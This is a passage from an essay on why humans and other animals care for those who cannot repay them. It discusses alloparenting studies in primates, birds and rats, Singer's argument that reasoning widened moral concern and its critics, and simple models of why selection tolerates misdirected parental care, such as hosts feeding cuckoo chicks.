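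Helping can benefit the helper even when the young are unrelated. In many primates, females learn to mother by handling other females' infants. A larger group may be safer from predators, and the young that a helper feeds may later help feed her own. Subordinate female meerkats and wolves that have never conceived sometimes produce milk for the dominant female's pups, which may make her more likely to tolerate the subordinates. In pied kingfishers, according to a chapter by J. David Ligon and D. Brent Burt in *Ecology and Evolution of Cooperative Breeding in Birds* (Koenig and Dickinson, 2004), unrelated males without mates bring food to a pair's nestlings and may later pair with the female. Bergmüller, Johnstone and colleagues note in *Integrating cooperative breeding into theoretical concepts of cooperation* that early explanations relied mainly on kinship, but more recent evidence suggests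 that direct benefits to the helper may also be important.

Most of these benefits do not depend on the baby repaying anyone, because the helper gains through shared genes, through experience or from other members of the group. A disposition that spread for these reasons would not need to depend on whether a particular infant could ever return the favour, which makes the view promising as an explanation of care for non-reciprocators. But it should depend on how much the helper has to give up. Hrdy reports that alloparents often babysit only when they have no better option, and may give food only when they don't need it themselves. The sister who has refused work in other towns for her brother's sake gives up far more than that.

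### Burkart's comparison of primates

If shared care made human ancestors more generous, it should have done the same to other primates. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested this in 24 groups from 15 species, ranging from lemurs to human children. They gave every group the same task to measure unprompted giving, in which an animal provides for others without being asked.

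The researchers put food on a sliding board outside the cage. An animal could pull a handle to bring the board within the group's reach, but it could not reach the food itself while holding the handle, and the board slid away when it let go. It therefore had to hold the board in place, getting nothing, while another animal ate. Each group had five sessions of 70 trials, alternating with sessions in which the board was empty. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two sessions in which food reached another member. Deliveries counted only if they were made by animals that pulled more when there was food to deliver. If a group kept giving, the researchers blocked access to the food with a fine mesh to see whether pulling declined once nobody could benefit.

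A family of lion tamarins, small South American monkeys that breed cooperatively, delivered food in nearly 99 per cent of trials in their last session, while the lion-tailed macaques delivered none. Burkart and colleagues compared several possible explanations, including brain size, cooperative hunting, close bonds between adults, and tolerance, measured by how evenly a group divided food. The amount of care that infants receive from individuals other than the mother predicted giving far better than any other factor. The researchers ranked the explanations by the Akaike information criterion, which scores how well a statistical model fits the data given its complexity. The second-best explanation, whether a species forms pair bonds, scored 16 points worse, and statisticians usually treat a gap of ten as decisive. Species with larger brains gave slightly less.

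The children came from three kindergarten groups in Zurich and did the task without a teacher in the room. Their score was within one standard deviation of what the researchers predicted from the other 14 species. Burkart and colleagues conclude that human ancestors acquired unprompted generosity as marmosets and tamarins did, by starting to share childcare. This would make unprompted generosity a convergent trait, since the two lineages separated more than 35 million years ago and the other great apes lack it.

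The evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest. Humans and the marmoset family are the only primates that breed cooperatively in the full sense, so the 15 species include very few independent cases. The researchers corrected for shared ancestry, but that cannot add independent cases. The task also demands much less than six weeks of night feeds. The giver spends only a little effort, and in a marmoset family the receiver is usually a healthy relative.

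### Critics and later tests

In *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?* (2015), Thornton and McAuliffe mainly argued against the idea that shared care improves animals' social intelligence. They found no compelling evidence that the abilities in question are unique to cooperative breeders or especially demanding. In a 2016 reply, Burkart and Carel van Schaik largely agreed. They held that shared care makes animals more tolerant and more motivated to give, and that any improvement on cognitive tasks is a side effect of this change in motivation.

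Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, also objected that Burkart's measure includes care by fathers, and that cooperative breeding often evolved in species where both parents already looked after the young. They saw no reason why helpers should need any motive beyond those that already make parents respond to an infant's begging or appearance, which is close to the by-product view. They added that marmosets and tamarins still have small brains for their size after about 20 million years, and seem to have used the extra help to raise more offspring. Hrdy therefore needs some further cause to explain how shared care led to bigger brains.

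Their most damaging point is that wild adult marmosets and tamarins hardly ever feed other adults, although that is largely what the laboratory task measures. They pass food almost entirely to the young. Mostly the young beg and the adult lets them take it, often after some resistance. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes more generous behaviour in captivity, where an adult with food may call the young and wait for them to come and get it. The adult gives this food unprompted, but again to infants and juveniles.

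Other teams have since given versions of the same task to more species. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues tested eight species in the crow family (*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, 2020). Brucks, Dam and colleagues tested four species of parrot (*Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, 2025). Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues tested a zoo group of bonobos (*Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, 2022), and Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues tested Japanese macaques living in semi-free conditions (*Prosociality in a despotic society*, 2023).

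| Species | Cooperative breeder? | Trials in which another animal got food | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) | Horn and colleagues |
| Carrion crow | Yes | 57% | Horn and colleagues |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70% and 0% (two groups) | Horn and colleagues |
| Rook | No | 2% | Horn and colleagues |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% | Brucks and colleagues |
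| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% | Brucks and colleagues |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% | Brucks and colleagues |
| Bonobo (adults) | No | 0% | Verspeek and colleagues |
| Japanese macaque | No | 69% | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |

The cooperative breeders all gave freely, but so did several species that do not breed cooperatively. The macaques are the hardest of these to explain, because the captive group in Burkart's study had scored zero. In the crow family, cooperative breeding predicted giving only among females, and the overall result was not robust when the researchers left out the jackdaws. The eclectus group had five birds. Two had learned to keep stepping on the perch to hurry along the trials in which they were fed, and without those two the group's rate of giving was about half as high. Cooperative breeders also do not always give. *Cooperatively breeding cottontop tamarins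 (Saguinus oedipus) do not donate rewards* (Cronin, Schroeder and colleagues, 2009) found that tamarins showed no preference for feeding their own long-term mates, even when it required nothing extra of them.

Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026), in *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, favour a broader explanation, in which animals help those they depend on, for example for shared childcare or alliances against rivals. In their study of six macaque species, pairs from the more despotic societies were better at pulling a string together to get food, but each animal cooperated with fewer partners. Dependence could explain why the Japanese macaques were so generous. It explains much less of the care given to those who cannot repay it, since nobody depends on the disabled brother or the old dog for such help.

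### Misplaced care as a first step

Ligon and Burt suggest a way to combine the two views, in which helping began as what they call misplaced parental care. In a species with helpless, slow-growing young, selection makes parents very sensitive to cues from needy infants. If the species also has some reason to stay at home after growing up, such as a territory worth inheriting, then young adults who already have this parental response live near begging chicks and feed them by mistake. If the feeding then benefits the helpers, through kinship or in some other way, selection preserves it.

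This explains why cooperative breeding is three times more likely to evolve in groups of species whose young are born helpless. Starting to care for another's young also looks easy. Natural History has a photograph of a Jack Russell terrier that chased a mother cat away and nursed the kittens herself, perhaps after a false pregnancy. According to *A neuroendocrine perspective on the origin and evolution of cooperative breeding*, the brain connections that control parental care and social behaviour are ancestral in birds, so a lineage can evolve helping by linking them, without needing anything very new. Living in family groups is not enough by itself, though. Siberian jays do this without breeding cooperatively, and WashU's *How did bird babysitting co-ops evolve?* describes them as having taken only the first step towards cooperative breeding.

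The biologist Ian Jamieson had gone further in 1989 with his "unselected hypothesis", which holds that helping needs no benefit of its own because it is simply the parental response to begging chicks. Koenig and Dickinson report that the hypothesis was strongly criticized as an account of what helping does for the helper, but has returned, stronger than before, as an account of how helping began. They think it fails for many living species, in which selection has clearly acted on helping since it began.

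Ligon and Burt's hypothesis, like Dawkins's example of the squawking nest, makes by-product and adaptation hard to tell apart. The first helper and a distant descendant may behave in exactly the same way, although only the descendant's helping is an adaptation. If human ancestors went through the same change, care for other people's babies began as a by-product of parental care and later became an adaptation.

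The evidence of design that Tooby and Cosmides look for could still show whether helping was itself selected or is a by-product of parental care. If helping is only a misdirected parental response, helpers should have no traits specialized for it. Koenig and Dickinson cite physiological traits in several birds that selection seems to have modified to make helping easier. Helpers might also adjust their effort to what they stand to gain, for instance by giving more to close relatives. A simple response to begging would not produce this adjustment.

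In primates, the best candidate for such a feature is the feeding of adults who have not begged, which Burkart found in some animals, because no infant is there to trigger a parental response. The critics' doubts about whether this happens in the wild therefore matter to the by-product question. Young female apes of other species are already eager to hold babies, so the human interest in other people's infants may not be new. Humans also regularly feed those infants, which is new and so is better evidence that selection added something beyond parental care.

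### From the group's children to strangers

In Edge's *Alloparenting*, the psychologist Abigail Marsh extends the argument to help between adults. She writes that in some foraging societies as many as twenty people look after a baby in a day, and that children with more alloparents are more likely to survive. She infers that evolution equipped people to notice and care about a wide range of vulnerable individuals. She thinks altruism towards unrelated adults, including strangers, is probably an exaptation of the brain mechanisms for alloparenting.

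This view has an advantage over accounts that start with mothers, including Preston's comparison with rats retrieving pups. Selection should usually make a mother favour her own young, so her response has to misfire to benefit the young of others. An alloparent's response already has to work for young that are not its own. But Marsh overstates the evidence when she writes that alloparenting is the best predictor, across primates, of costly altruism towards unrelated others and even strangers. The animals in Burkart's study gave food to members of their own group, and gave up very little by doing so.

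People who donate a kidney to a stranger come much closer to what she describes. They undergo surgery and permanently lose an organ, and neither kinship nor the expectation of a returned favour explains why. But the recipient is typically an adult whom the donor may never see, so the donor is responding to the knowledge that somebody is ill, not to a round face or a cry. If an alloparental mechanism is at work, it must respond to need that a person understands only in the abstract, which is possible on Batson's account but not on Lorenz's. Such donors are also very rare, while a disposition to look after the group's children would presumably be common to nearly everyone, so something else must distinguish the few who donate.

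Marsh's word "exaptation" also fits only if helping strangers brought the helpers' ancestors some benefit. Otherwise such help is a by-product of alloparenting.

Burkart and colleagues explain generosity to non-relatives only within the group. They note that unrelated animals that join a group of cooperative breeders often behave like the related helpers, and that human foragers have obligations to their partners' families. Generosity could have spread from there to everyone in the group. This explanation fits the foster carer well, because an ancestral adult would seldom have held a baby from outside her own group, so a response to any baby within reach would have been enough. It fits the disabled brother and the dog less well. The brother was born into the group, but he will never help to raise its children, and caring for a grown man is poor practice for motherhood, while the dog was never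 one of the children the group had to raise.

Shared care does not make animals kind to infants in general, either. Hrdy points out that some dominant female meerkats and marmosets kill their daughters' young, which would otherwise compete with their own for help. Selection for helping within a breeding group should produce care that drops sharply outside the group, yet people send money to children in countries they will never visit and sit up at night with dying pets. A defender of the view can reply that the proper domain of human care is the group's children, and that strangers and animals fall only within its actual domain. But this reply also explains care for strangers and animals as a by-product, of alloparental care instead of parental care.

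## The view that reasoning and culture extended concern beyond instinct

Instinct may have equipped people to care for their own young, and perhaps for other children in their group, while something else extended that care to everyone else. In *The Expanding Circle*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gives the best-known argument that reasoning did this. He accepts that natural selection made human ancestors help their relatives, those who helped them in return and, more weakly, other members of their group. He thinks their concern widened because they began to talk and had to justify themselves to one another.

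Suppose a woman takes nuts that others have gathered but objects when anyone takes hers. A dog doesn't have to explain why it growls at one stranger and wags its tail at another, but her companions can ask her what the difference is. They won't accept the answer that she gains in one case and loses in the other. She needs a reason the whole group could accept, perhaps that she is a great warrior and warriors deserve more. She may have picked this reason because it suits her, but it commits her to giving equally good warriors as many nuts, and to taking fewer when she can no longer fight.

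Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it cannot tell where it will take them. The first people to count by cutting notches in sticks did not know that counting would lead to square roots and irrational numbers. Similarly, someone who accepts that her own interests matter no more than her neighbour's may come to ask why her society's interests should matter more than another society's. She cannot answer that it is hers, because she has already rejected that kind of reason for favouring herself. The same question arises about other species. Singer extends concern only to beings that can feel, since nothing anyone does can matter to something that cannot feel.

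One of his historical examples is inheritance law. Many European states once confiscated a foreigner's property when he died. Revolutionary France abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code soon restricted the new right to citizens of countries that gave French people the same right, a legal form of reciprocal altruism. France dropped this restriction in 1819.

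On this account, the interests of the disabled brother and the old dog count because both can suffer, whether or not they look like babies or can offer anything in return. But impartial reasoning does not explain why the sister should look after her own brother rather than somebody else's, and the money the dog's owner spends on three medicines might relieve more suffering at an animal shelter. Singer's argument better explains why taxpayers who have never met the brother think they should help support him than why his sister gets up at night to turn him in bed.

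### From seeing a reason to acting on it

The Finnish philosopher Edward Westermarck had also noticed that moral concern tends to widen, but he attributed this to a growth in altruistic feeling as communities became larger. Singer agrees that larger communities played a part but doubts that feeling could be the main cause, because natural selection should have eliminated a broad benevolence that brought no return. Selection would not have eliminated reasoning, which helps people find food and avoid danger, even if it sometimes led them to help strangers. On Singer's account, then, concern for strangers is also a by-product, but of intelligence rather than parental care.

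People can follow an argument without acting on it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that reason only helps people get what they already want. Singer partly agrees. He accepts that reasoning must combine with some desire before anyone acts, and suggests that this desire is a dislike of inconsistency, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. In his account, people first reason impartially to defend themselves to others, and then find that they prefer to live by their conclusions. He admits that older desires to benefit oneself and one's family are often stronger, and that a hypocrite who argues impartially in public and pursues self-interest in private need not be inconsistent.

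Singer's evidence from blood donation supports both sides. More than a million people a year in Britain gave blood without pay to patients they would never meet. When the researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had first given, fewer than 2 per cent mentioned anything like self-interest. Yet 94 per cent of the population gave no blood, and Singer thinks many of them reasoned at least as well as some of the donors.

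Kidney donation is a similar case with a much greater sacrifice. Nielsen (2026), in *The Unimagined Good*, describes Zell Kravinsky, an American businessman who read in 2003 that about one kidney donor in 4,000 dies from the operation. He concluded that keeping both kidneys while someone died for lack of one would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. He went to the hospital in secret because his wife strongly opposed the donation. The calculation persuaded him, so argument seems to have been at least part of the cause. But he had already given away millions of dollars and was looking for more ways to help. Nielsen admits that he has no good reply to the same argument, and he has not donated a kidney.

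### An argument from impartial benevolence

Singer later worked with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek on a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had left unsolved. Sidgwick found two principles equally compelling, although they can conflict. According to rational egoism, each person has most reason to pursue their own good. According to universal benevolence, the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other. In 2012, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argued that facts about evolution favour the second principle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

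1. Natural selection can explain why people favour themselves, their relatives and those who help them.
2. Neither selection nor any other process that is indifferent to moral truth can explain the belief in universal benevolence.
3. An intuition is most trustworthy when it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and no process of that kind explains it.
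4. Universal benevolence meets these conditions and the partial principles do not, so people should credit it to reason and trust it more.

On this view, selection favoured a general ability to reason because it was useful, but people can also use that ability to discover truths that do not help them survive, as they do in advanced mathematics. Believing in universal benevolence therefore need not have helped anyone survive.

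The by-product view threatens the second premise, because the belief that everyone matters might be a side effect of something selection favoured. Suppose parental tenderness responds to helplessness in general, and people who can imagine distant strangers extend it to them, as Batson proposes. They might then find it self-evident that everyone matters, whether or not it is true. In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) also argues that evolutionary explanations can undermine belief in benevolence as well as belief in self-interest.

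This objection explains concern for strangers better than it explains equal concern. Parents favour their own children, so a misdirected parental response should make someone dote on one kitten without concluding that every kitten matters as much. The idea of equality must come from somewhere else, and Singer's story about the nuts suggests one source, since the woman's companions would not accept a reason that favoured her alone. But they would have pressed her in the same way whether or not impartiality was true, so this explanation does not save the second premise either.

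The claim of independent agreement is also open to doubt. Singer finds versions of the golden rule in Confucius, the Jewish and Christian traditions and the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*. Crisp (2025), in a reassessment that shares the original paper's title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, replies that these traditions mostly base duties on roles and reciprocity, which differs greatly from counting everyone's good equally. They also generally approve of some self-love, so an egoist could claim their support too.

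Crisp now finds egoism easier to undermine than benevolence. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away things of value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good. The first group seems less rational to him. The comparison gives a reason for impartiality that does not depend on history, though it does not show how humans came to care about strangers.

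### Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a moral belief

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that an evolutionary explanation can remove the justification for a moral belief but cannot show that the belief is false. In the paper's example, someone who learns that he admires a cult leader only because the cult brainwashed him loses his grounds for admiring the leader, though the leader might deserve it. It makes little difference whether a moral belief came from an adaptation or a by-product, since either could have produced it regardless of its truth.

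Kahane argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot use such evolutionary explanations as selectively as they need to. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but does not specify what that good is. To apply it, people need a further belief, such as that suffering is bad. That belief has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants.

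If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that parents should favour their own children, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves almost no familiar goods or harms for universal benevolence to take into account. But if people may keep believing that suffering is bad because it still seems true on reflection, many parents will defend favouring their children on the same ground.

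The best reply is that people in pain can feel how bad it is, so they do not have to rely on an inherited intuition. A parent feels strong love for her child but has no comparable experience of the child mattering more than other children. Kahane answers that experiencing what pain is like differs from perceiving that it is objectively bad, and evolution might explain why people move so easily from one to the other. There is a real difference between the belief that pain is bad and the parent's belief that her child matters more. But even if a woman in agony cannot doubt that her own pain is bad, she needs a further argument to show that a stranger's pain gives her a reason to act.

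Kahane's argument also implies that if the sister learns her tenderness began as a response to infants, she has no more reason to doubt that her brother's comfort matters than to doubt that her own toothache matters.

### Safety, wealth and a flexible capacity

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give less weight to argument and more to the conditions in which people live. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they start with what they call the inclusivist anomaly. Many people now believe that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself and that severely disabled people have a right to support, and many governments spend large sums on enforcing such rights. This is surprising if morality evolved to help groups cooperate and compete, because such animals and people cannot reward a society for including them or punish it for leaving them out.

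Buchanan and Powell doubt that the anomaly is a by-product of older traits. Humans have had the relevant emotions and reasoning abilities for at least tens of thousands of years, but morality this inclusive became common only recently. They also reject the suggestion that television and photographs now trigger an empathy that evolved for small groups. In the Rwandan genocide, most victims died within arm's reach of killers who could see and hear their distress, and many of the killers were their neighbours.

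These objections count heavily against explaining a whole moral code as a reflex, but less against explaining one person's care that way. Disability rights are recent, but people could have nursed disabled brothers long before then. Buchanan and Powell also allow that a by-product can appear late if it depends on a change in the environment, provided that those who defend this explanation can identify the change.

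Their own theory depends on such a change, though they do not regard the result as a by-product. They think humans inherited a flexible capacity that develops differently depending on conditions, much as some water fleas grow armour only when they detect predators. People who detect signs that once accompanied attack, disease or competition from outsiders develop a morality that excludes outsiders. When people are safe and prosperous, they can develop a more inclusive morality through culture. Institutions then lead people to treat strangers well even if they feel little for them.

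On this theory, inclusive morality depends on favourable conditions, and societies can lose it. Buchanan and Powell predict that concern will narrow if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. A false rumour that migrants are spreading disease might therefore make people less generous even in a rich and healthy country. Sauer (2019) objects that the theory concedes too much to those who think human nature sets strict limits on moral progress, because it makes inclusion unrealistic in the harsh conditions where people need it most.

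### Differences between societies and periods

The explanations make different predictions about where and when people will care for those who cannot repay them.

| Main source of wider concern | Between societies | Between periods |
|---|---|---|
| Argument (Singer) | Wider where people debate freely and meet outsiders | Slow widening, with setbacks |
| Culture acting on a flexible capacity (Buchanan and Powell) | Wider where people are safe and prosperous | Widens or narrows with actual and perceived threats |
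| Instinct triggered by cues | Much the same everywhere | Little change unless people encounter different cues |

The history of slavery is hard to explain by cues alone, since enslaved people had human faces and cried in pain throughout. It is also hard to explain by Singer's appeal to reasoning. Nielsen describes how Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, condemned slavery outright in 379, arguing that nobody could own a being made in God's image. Almost everyone ignored him, and by Nielsen's account some 1,200 years passed before others rediscovered the idea and slowly began to act on it. Singer can reply that powerful interests may block an argument for a long time. But if a good argument can fail for that long, its success must depend heavily on something else, such as institutions willing to adopt it.

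Singer also cites the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who claimed that people need good reasoning skills to reach the higher stages of moral thought. If reasoning widens concern, better reasoners should on average be more impartial. Some studies support this, but Singer acknowledges that others find no correlation, and that Kohlberg's scoring may favour articulate people.

The views also differ in their predictions about who will receive care. An impartial reasoner would give a rat's pain as much weight as similar pain in a puppy, while someone responding to cues would be expected to favour the puppy. Singer observes that older animal welfare organisations cared a great deal about pets and little about less appealing animals, as the cue-based view predicts. He sees the later animal rights movement as a step beyond this.

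Another possibility is that people feel tenderness by instinct but learn from their culture who besides babies deserves help. If so, responses to babies should vary less between societies than the treatment of disabled adults or animals does.

### Whether reasoning would be enough for a machine

In 1981, Singer wrote that rational, social beings in a remote galaxy would probably develop standards that tended towards impartiality, as humans have. If he is right, different kinds of rational, social beings tend to develop impartial concern independently, and an artificial learner that reasoned well might develop it too.

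His account of motivation makes this less likely. The woman with the nuts lives among people who can demand an explanation and withhold their cooperation, and she already cares about some of them. An artificial learner might reason well without being in that position. It might not mind inconsistency, and even if it did, it could be consistent while caring about nobody. Singer concedes that the principle that everyone should pursue only their own interests is not self-contradictory. If reasoning only extends existing concern, it might lead a learner that cared about a few people to care about more, but it would not lead a learner that cared about nobody to start caring.

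In his afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer gave up part of his original argument and became more open to the idea that objective moral truths exist. Following the British philosopher Derek Parfit, he now distinguished having a reason to act from being motivated to act. Someone may know that a donation would save ten children, and so have a reason to give, yet not care about the children. An artificial learner might likewise work out that the disabled brother's discomfort matters and explain why better than his sister could, yet do nothing to relieve it.

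## If such care is a mistake, why has selection not removed it?

Parental care, shared childcare and intelligence may each have produced some care for those who cannot repay it as a side effect. But a mother who fed only her own young would have more to give them, and her descendants should eventually outnumber those of a mother who fed any infant nearby. Anyone who calls such care a mistake therefore has to explain why it has survived. Either more selective carers would have left fewer descendants, or selection has not had time to make carers more selective.

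### Kinship has to be inferred

Hamilton's rule concerns shared genes, which no animal can see, so animals rely on cues that accompanied kinship in the past. *To eat or to care?* (2025), a study of poison frogs, distinguishes direct cues, such as smell, sound and appearance, from indirect ones, such as where the young are or how long ago they hatched. An animal that relies on either can mistake a stranger's young for its own and waste care on them, or mistake its own young for a stranger's and reject them.

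Humans seem to rely on cues too. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, questioned more than 600 people about their brothers and sisters. They proposed that the mind continually estimates how closely related we are to each familiar person, and that this "kinship index" affects both our willingness to help that person and our disgust at the thought of sex with them. One cue is seeing one's own mother look after a newborn, since among foragers a baby in her constant care was very probably her child. A younger sibling cannot have seen an older one's infancy, so has to use a second cue, the number of years the two lived together while their parents were raising them.

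The answers fitted this proposal. More years together went with more help and more disgust only among people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn. In 128 pairs of an older and a younger sibling, having seen the newborn with one's mother correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and helping fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when they controlled for having seen the newborn with one's mother.

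Years of living together also predicted participants' feelings better than their beliefs about kinship did, and predicted help even when participants believed that the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) also found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. These findings are correlations from questionnaires about siblings, not parents, but they suggest that knowing someone is unrelated does not stop a feeling that other cues have triggered. This may be why the foster carer feels tender towards a newborn she knows is not hers.

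The sister, by contrast, is right about who her brother is. If she is older than him, she probably saw her mother nurse him. Her care fails Hamilton's rule because he will never have children, which neither cue indicates.

Experiments show that such cues can lead rats to help strangers of another strain. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut in a plastic tube that only the free rat could open. Over 12 daily sessions, 10 of 12 white rats learned to free strangers of their own strain, but only 4 of 16 learned to free strangers of a black-and-white strain. Of 12 white rats that had first shared a cage with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, 8 freed strangers of that strain.

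The researchers also moved newborn white pups into black-and-white litters, where they grew up with almost no contact with other white rats. As adults, five of eight freed black-and-white strangers, but only one of eight freed white strangers. That one was the only rat in the experiment to have met another white pup after its eyes opened. The groups were small, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Fostered rats were also more anxious than others. No group was fostered within its own strain, so the researchers could not tell whether the move or the unfamiliar company caused this. But all the fostered rats had much the same upbringing, so anxiety does not explain why more of them freed black-and-white strangers than white ones.

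Freeing an adult male from a tube is not parental care. Still, a rule of helping animals that resemble its housemates would work well for a wild rat, because its housemates are usually relatives. The experiment made the rule fail by changing the housemates, and the rats had no way to discover the error. Lieberman and colleagues argue similarly that people could learn which cues best predict kinship only if they already knew who their relatives were. So only selection could correct such a rule, and selection acts on how well the rule works on average.

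### What an error costs

A small model shows when selection would correct such errors. Suppose a parent finds an infant that shows the usual cues, such as crying and lying in the right place. Let p be the chance that the infant is the parent's own. Their relatedness, r, is 0.5 if it is and zero if it is not. Care raises the infant's lifetime reproduction by b = 0.4 and lowers the parent's by c = 0.02. The values of b and c are illustrative and do not come from any species.

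A parent who cares for every such infant gains an average of p × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2p, per infant and loses 0.02 each time. The gain exceeds the loss whenever p is greater than 0.1. A parent who fed every infant would therefore do better than one who fed none, even if four in five of the infants belonged to somebody else.

Selection may also have a choosier parent to work with. Imagine one who turns away every outsider but mistakes 5 per cent of her own young for outsiders. She saves 0.02 on each outsider, which averages (1 − p) × 0.02 per infant. Each of her own young that she turns away loses her 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, which averages p × 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.009p. Being choosy pays only if

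0.02(1 − p) > 0.009p

which means that p has to be below about 0.69, even if checking takes no time or energy.

| Chance that the infant is one's own | Saved on outsiders | Lost on own young | Net effect of being choosy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0040 | 0.0072 | −0.0032 |
| 0.3 | 0.0140 | 0.0027 | +0.0113 |

Selection still favours a parent that feeds every infant when p is 0.8, even though one infant in five is not its own, but it favours a choosy parent by a wide margin when p is 0.3. The herring gulls Hamilton discusses fit this well, since p is close to 1 until their chicks start to wander.

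The result depends heavily on how much the care burdens the parent. If c is 0.1 instead of 0.02, caring for every infant yields a net benefit only when p is above 0.5, and being choosy is better unless p is above about 0.95. Selection should therefore act much more weakly against a minute of mistaken comforting than against two years of mistaken breastfeeding.

In the model, parents are also prone to error in telling infants apart. If the choosy parent turned away only 1 per cent of her own young, selection would favour being choosy for any p up to about 0.92. A human mother rarely doubts which baby she gave birth to, so she could be choosy with little risk of rejecting her own. The argument from recognition errors is therefore weaker for human mothers than for gulls, unless tenderness depends on older cues and is largely unaffected by what the mother knows, as the findings on adoptive siblings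 suggest.

Treating every outsider as unrelated is also unrealistic, because in a small band many of the other infants would be nieces, nephews and cousins. A cousin has r = 1/8, so with the original figures rb is 0.05, which is more than double the cost. By Hamilton's rule, feeding a cousin by mistake would then increase the parent's inclusive fitness.

### How often the nearest infant is one's own

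The model's result depends on p, which in turn depends on how animals live. In *Parental investment without kin recognition*, Aktipis and Fernandez-Duque (2010) studied this with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals that each follow simple rules. Parents and offspring could not recognise one another. Parents gave off benefits for a time after reproducing, and offspring moved in whichever direction the benefits increased.

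In Aktipis and Fernandez-Duque's simulation, parents who relied on being near their offspring gave most of their investment to the right ones when individuals moved around little, did not gather in groups, and stopped investing soon after reproducing. Otherwise, much of it went to other parents' offspring or to nobody. Aktipis and Fernandez-Duque suggest that recognition and attachment may exist to prevent this waste. People live in groups, travel, and feed their children for well over a decade, so a human parent who relied on being nearby would often feed the wrong child. The simulation is therefore evidence against the idea that human parents never needed to be selective.

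Another simulation, described in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), let the parental behaviour itself evolve. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid with edible plants. A small neural network controlled each agent, and each newborn received a randomly altered copy of its parent's network. The agents had no score to maximise. They died if they ran out of energy and could reproduce if they had enough. An agent could also give a neighbour one plant's worth of its own energy, which did nothing to help the giver survive.

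Feeding became more common, and more selectively aimed at the feeder's own offspring, in worlds where it did more to lengthen infants' lives. In separate tests, hiding from the agents which infants were their own weakened this pattern, and placing newborns at random on the grid instead of beside their parents weakened it considerably more. Parents thus depended more on staying close than on recognition, and any infant placed near them would meet that condition. The result needs some caution because offspring were near-copies of a single parent. With relatedness (r) close to 1 instead of 0.5, care evolves more easily than in mammals.

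Some wild animals care for many young that are not their own. Lee, Heim and Meyer (2016), in *Genetic evidence for prevalence of alloparental care*, tested the parentage of young in *Perissodus microlepis*, a fish from Lake Tanganyika whose males and females guard their broods together. Between 5 and 57 per cent of the young in a brood came from other parents, with an average of 28 per cent, so p was about 0.72. The carers may lose nothing by this. Lee and colleagues favour the "selfish shepherd" hypothesis, in which extra young make a predator more likely to take another parent's offspring instead of the carers' own. If so, c, the carers' loss, could be zero or negative, and accepting outsiders would not have to be a mistake.

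Males of two glassfrog species also look after unrelated eggs if they are already tending their own. *Alloparental care in glassfrogs* (2021) reports an experiment that placed strangers' eggs in males' territories. Males with eggs of their own adopted the new ones, while males without eggs abandoned their territories. A male with his own eggs has good reason to stay and guard whatever is there, and the adopters went on to attract new clutches. They did not seem to distinguish their own eggs from the others, so care appears to depend on whether the male already has eggs rather than on whose eggs he is guarding.

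Male house sparrows might have benefited from more selective care, because their partners may mate with other males, so some of the chicks they feed are not their own. Lattore, Nakagawa and colleagues (2019), in *No evidence for kin recognition in a passerine bird*, swapped chicks between nests and expected fathers to work less hard for unrelated broods, but found no sign that fathers could tell whether chicks were their own. It remains unclear whether sparrows cannot evolve a reliable test or would lose too many of their own chicks by using one.

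### Why small birds feed cuckoos

The cuckoo is the best-known beneficiary of misdirected parental care. A female common cuckoo lays her egg in a smaller bird's nest, and her chick pushes the host's eggs or young out. The host then feeds the chick until it is several times the host's size. According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, a young cuckoo's mouth is much brighter and redder than the mouths of the host's own chicks. Yet even hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs never reject the chick.

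Some biologists think that hosts are still evolving a defence against the cuckoo. Others think that hosts do best by accepting the cuckoo, because any form of rejection would do more harm than good. *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (Lotem 1993) supports the second view with a model that explains why the same bird can be good at recognizing foreign eggs but very bad at recognizing foreign chicks.

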